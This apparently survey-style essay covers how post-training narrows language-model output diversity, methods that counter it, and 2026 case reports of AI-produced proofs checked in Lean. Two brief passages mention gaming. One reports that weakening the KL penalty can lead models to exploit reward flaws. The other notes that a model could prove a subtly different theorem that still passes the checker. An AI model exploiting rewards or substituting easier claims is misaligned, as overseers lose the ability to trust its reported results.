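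Varied answers can be useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each method and trained smaller models on them. Without this training, the smaller models answered 32.8% of test questions correctly. Training raised this to 36.1% with problems from verbalized sampling and 34.3% with those from plain lists, but lowered it to 30.6% with the repetitive problems from direct requests.

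### Changing what training rewards

Soft Preference Learning is the method in which Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight instead of tying it to the KL penalty. If γ is the weight on entropy and β the weight on answers that the old model found probable, the best model is

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(β/γ) × exp(r(y)/γ).

When γ equals β, this is the ordinary optimum. Raising γ alone works like raising the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. In the letter example, where judges scored "drawer" 0.1 above the other words and β was 0.05, doubling γ to 0.1 lowers the probability of "drawer" from 76% to 56% and raises the entropy from 1.00 to 1.41 bits.

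When γ is 1, the model chooses between answers that were equally common before training in the same proportions as the judges did. Slocum and colleagues got the best results between this setting and the ordinary one. This fits their view that ordinary training exaggerates the majority's preference, but it also suggests that fully reproducing the judges' disagreements goes too far.

Another approach is to adjust the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues used a formula to show that equal rewards keep correct answers in their old proportions, and their formula also gives a correction. Subtracting β times the natural logarithm of an answer's old probability from its reward cancels out the old probabilities, making all correct answers equally likely. At a β of 0.05, a correct proof one-fifteenth as common as another would get about 0.14 more reward. Only correct answers must get this adjustment, or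 rare nonsense would gain reward as well.

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the answer's current probability, which leads the model to give answers in proportion to their rewards. If there were only two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, they would appear about 53% and 47% of the time. They argue that the KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse, and only sets how close the model stays to its old behaviour. The method suits tasks in which wrong answers score zero. But in fiction, a million mediocre stories with a reward of 0.1 each would as a group be 100 times as likely as a thousand good ones with a reward of 1 each.

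A simpler change is to weaken or remove the KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026) reviews such changes in reasoning tasks and finds that they can widen the range of solutions a model reaches over repeated attempts. But they often make training unstable, lower accuracy at the first attempt or lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward. These mixed results fit Slocum and colleagues' analysis of the penalty.

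### Protecting the choice of subject

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* instead separates what a text is about from how well it answers the request. During pretraining, short tags describing the topic, people, places and actions come before each passage. During supervised fine-tuning, each example answer also comes with tags, but the loss excludes them, so the model learns how to answer without directly learning which subjects to prefer. After training, when someone asks for a story, the model first generates tags, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", and then writes a story to fit them.

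The researchers trained models of three sizes and measured the entropy of eight features of the models' stories, including setting, genre and the main character's name.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With protected tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

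The paper's headline figure of 85% is for the largest model. Protected tags hardly affected that model's accuracy, which averaged 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its stories were also more varied at the same judged quality. Coherence was still limited in models this small, and one sample story includes the words "the cities grew strange, and humans became less relatable to one another".

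The main drawback is that developers have to use another language model to tag the pretraining text and then train from scratch. When the researchers added tags only during fine-tuning, diversity stayed close to the ordinary level. They did not test whether the benefit survives preference training.

### Changing the examples

The same paper directly tests the effect of training data, which Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of training routes did not. The researchers fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 simple stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. More varied examples led to more varied output with ordinary fine-tuning, but this effect was much weaker with protected tags. Narrow examples can therefore cause narrow output even without judges or rewards.

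If so, examples with the right amount of variety should correct a model that has too little or too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this by calculating how often two random answers to the same question match. In the letter example, two people would choose the same word 38% of the time, while two draws from a model at a temperature of 0.5 would match 50% of the time. The ratio of the model's rate to people's is 1.3, and a ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's.

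The paper proves that the difference between the two matching rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, measured with natural logarithms. In the example, the limit is 0.25 and the actual difference is 0.12. A model that has learned the human distribution well therefore can't be much less varied than people.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. One model that started near that level rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

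On programming problems, two of the models started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. The comparison included any valid Python program, whether or not it solved the problem, so some of the variety may have come from mistakes.

These results support the data explanation. But survey answers come from a short list, and thousands of people have answered each question. Few collections contain thousands of human stories written for the same prompt.

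In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used example stories written by other language models. They paired each prompt with several stories chosen to cover as many kinds of content as possible. They also added random noise to the vectors that represent certain special tokens in the prompt, so that the model could learn to write a different story for each draw of the noise. The table gives their results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The quality scores, out of 100, come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

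| Method | What it changes | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Adds example stories | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | The prompt | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| GEM | The fine-tuning objective, to favour entropy | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| PRISM with randomly chosen stories | Adds noise | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| PRISM without noise | The choice of stories | 40.1 | 41.8 |
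| PRISM | The choice of stories, and adds noise | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Choosing varied stories instead of random ones raised PRISM's diversity from 36.8 to 41.4, which again suggests that the data is a cause. But changing only the prompt or the objective led to nearly the same diversity, so we can't identify the cause of the narrowing from the success of any one remedy. PRISM differed more in quality, scoring 8.7 points higher than verbalized sampling. However, Xu and colleagues had to collect and select stories from several other models and then retrain this one, while verbalized sampling needs only a longer prompt.

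## Case reports of new ideas and discoveries from the same models

In the autumn of 2026, language models produced several mathematical results that refute the claim that a model can only return what people already expect. That claim is stronger than the argument that a writer's own insight is lost, which is about how much the person contributed. Mathematics is a good test because a computer can confirm that a proof is right, however strange it looks.

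### A code nobody expected

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough.

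Suppose every guest at a large party gets a coloured hat. For each pair of friends, a rule matches every colour one of them could wear with exactly one colour for the other. If some choice of hats satisfies all the rules, the host can easily find one by picking a colour for one guest, following the rules from friend to friend, and starting again with another colour if two rules clash. The conjecture is about parties where a few rules have to be broken. It says that if there are enough colours and P ≠ NP (as most computer scientists believe), no efficient method can always find hats that satisfy even 1% of the rules when some choice satisfies 99%.

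Proofs in this area often use a redundant code for each choice, so that checking a few digits can expose a bad assignment. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes texts about the new proof from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the long code and the short code that specialists know. She still thought there might be a proof using another code that she considered more natural.

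She wrote her messages on the evening of the release, when hardly anyone had understood the proof, so her view of its originality could change. The paper comes with a version of the proof that a computer has checked, so the proof's correctness doesn't depend on her view.

In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation at all if it could consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model proved that it could, which Aaronson describes as the opposite of what most researchers expected.

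### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a simple version that treats each whole number x as if it had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The hypothesis is that the true count of primes up to any point stays about as close to the count expected from those chances as ordinary chance variation would allow.

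On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of a hypothesis that most mathematicians had long believed but nobody had proved.

Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded together in a simpler setting. The argument is derived from one that the mathematician Stepanov used on an analogous problem. Claude then took the lead, and some of its steps amazed Alpöge. Because Alpöge steered the work, the case doesn't show what Claude would have done with a one-line prompt. Claude had made less progress when it was asked earlier to resolve the hypothesis, but it found a different new result, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request.

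People may have been close to a proof too. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted Alessandro Masullo's proposed proof of a generalised version of the hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been examining it for months, and Vakil asked others to help check it. Even if Masullo's proof holds up, readers could not have predicted Claude's proof from the published literature.

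Other results look more like new combinations of known methods, though these can still be surprising. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the paper presenting the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also includes a new sieve (a technique for counting primes). They quote the number theorist Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis.

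### Probable to the model, surprising to the reader

These cases show that models can produce text that readers don't expect. This can happen even if the model picks fairly probable tokens at every step. After a long stretch of reasoning, the next line of a proof may be highly probable to the model, even though a mathematician who hasn't followed that reasoning would never have guessed it.

These case reports are also consistent with the limit that training data sets on a model's information about the world. A proof follows from axioms, much as the digits of π follow from a formula, so the training data can contain everything a proof requires without containing the proof.

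Mathematicians can learn from a new proof only if they can read it. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI, and complained of irrelevant citations and unexplained steps. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of computer code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. Its November 22 draft is 265 pages long and still rests on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright. A text can thus contain a new and correct idea but convey very little of it to a reader, so these proofs are not evidence that models write well.

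### How selection recovers rare ideas

A model can be wrong nearly every time and still make a discovery, if there is a way to identify the right answer. Suppose each attempt has a 0.001 probability of producing a correct idea. In 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that the idea appears at least once is about 99.3% (1 − 0.999^5,000).

| Probability per attempt | Chance of success in 5,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a 99% chance |
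|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Practically 100% | 460 |
| 0.001 | 99.3% | 4,600 |
| 0.0001 | 39% | 46,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.5% | 4.6 million |

Diversity collapse, which Karouzos and colleagues measured across the stages of post-training, can move an idea down this table. Suppose a model tries a familiar but wrong approach 99.9% of the time and the correct one 0.1% of the time. If training squares the odds between them, as halving the temperature would, the probability of trying the correct approach drops to about one in a million. The chance of finding it at least once in 5,000 attempts falls from 99.3% to 0.5%.

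Training can also make an idea more likely to appear. In the earlier example of two correct proofs, rewarding correct answers made the unusual proof six times as common. Such training helps discovery as long as the model finds the rare correct answer often enough to be rewarded for it.

Independent attempts are also an inefficient way to search. Suppose a proof needs three ideas, each of which the model gets right one time in ten. A complete attempt then succeeds one time in 1,000. If the model can test each idea before going on to the next, it needs an average of ten tries per idea, or 30 in all. This is one reason long reasoning can achieve more than repeated short answers.

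Long reasoning seems to explain the October results better than repeated attempts do. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens, enough for many false starts within one response. But OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't see how most of the searches went.

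### What the checker adds

Many of these proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. Unlike the judgments in preference training, the result of this check doesn't depend on how familiar the proof looks. If the check picks out the one correct idea among 1,000, it adds about 10 bits of information about which idea is right.

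Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so a model could prove a slightly different theorem and Lean would accept it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers ruled this out for the Riemann hypothesis. They used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the expert-vetted statement in Mathlib, a shared library. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Rubinstein also found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

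Proofs without such a check have been less reliable. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its October proofs and repaired 14 others, although Leech and colleagues say that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. On November 20, Aaronson observed that several AI results had been retracted, but none that had a Lean certificate.

### Chosen successes

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published results for only 372 of them, or about 9%. By the company's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. Solving even 6% of open problems is extraordinary. An earlier batch of ten major results came without a count of the problems tried, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major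 Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

Successes selected for case reports show what a model can do but aren't evidence of its typical output. The model that devised a new code for the Unique Games Conjecture might still name a character Elara in most of its stories. To find out, someone would have to sample its stories at random, as the repeated-sampling studies did with other models.

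### Ideas that no program can check

In most fields, reviewers make mistakes, so an accepted idea may still be wrong. Suppose again that one idea in 1,000 is correct, and that a reviewer recognises every correct idea but also wrongly accepts 1% of the others. Out of 5,000 ideas, the reviewer will accept about 5 correct ones and 50 wrong ones. Only about one in 11 accepted ideas is correct, and generating more ideas doesn't improve that ratio. A reviewer who prefers familiar ideas might also reject some of the correct ones.

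In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research ideas, and others scored these alongside ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel (5.64 out of 10, against 4.84 for the researchers' ideas) but slightly less feasible. However, they agreed with one another about which ideas were good only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

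The model's ideas had also been screened. For each topic, Claude generated about 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct, and a program ranked them. This much repetition undermines the calculation for independent attempts, because later attempts mostly repeat earlier ideas. A person who saw only the top-ranked proposals would not have noticed the repetition.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. After the ideas were carried out, the model's scores fell more than the experts' on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures.

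The final ranking is uncertain because there were only 43 projects, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far weaker than the models of 2026. The larger drop is still good evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's proposals. They could tell from a proposal that an idea was unusual, but finding out whether it was good took weeks of work. Testing 5,000 ideas this way would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one researcher.
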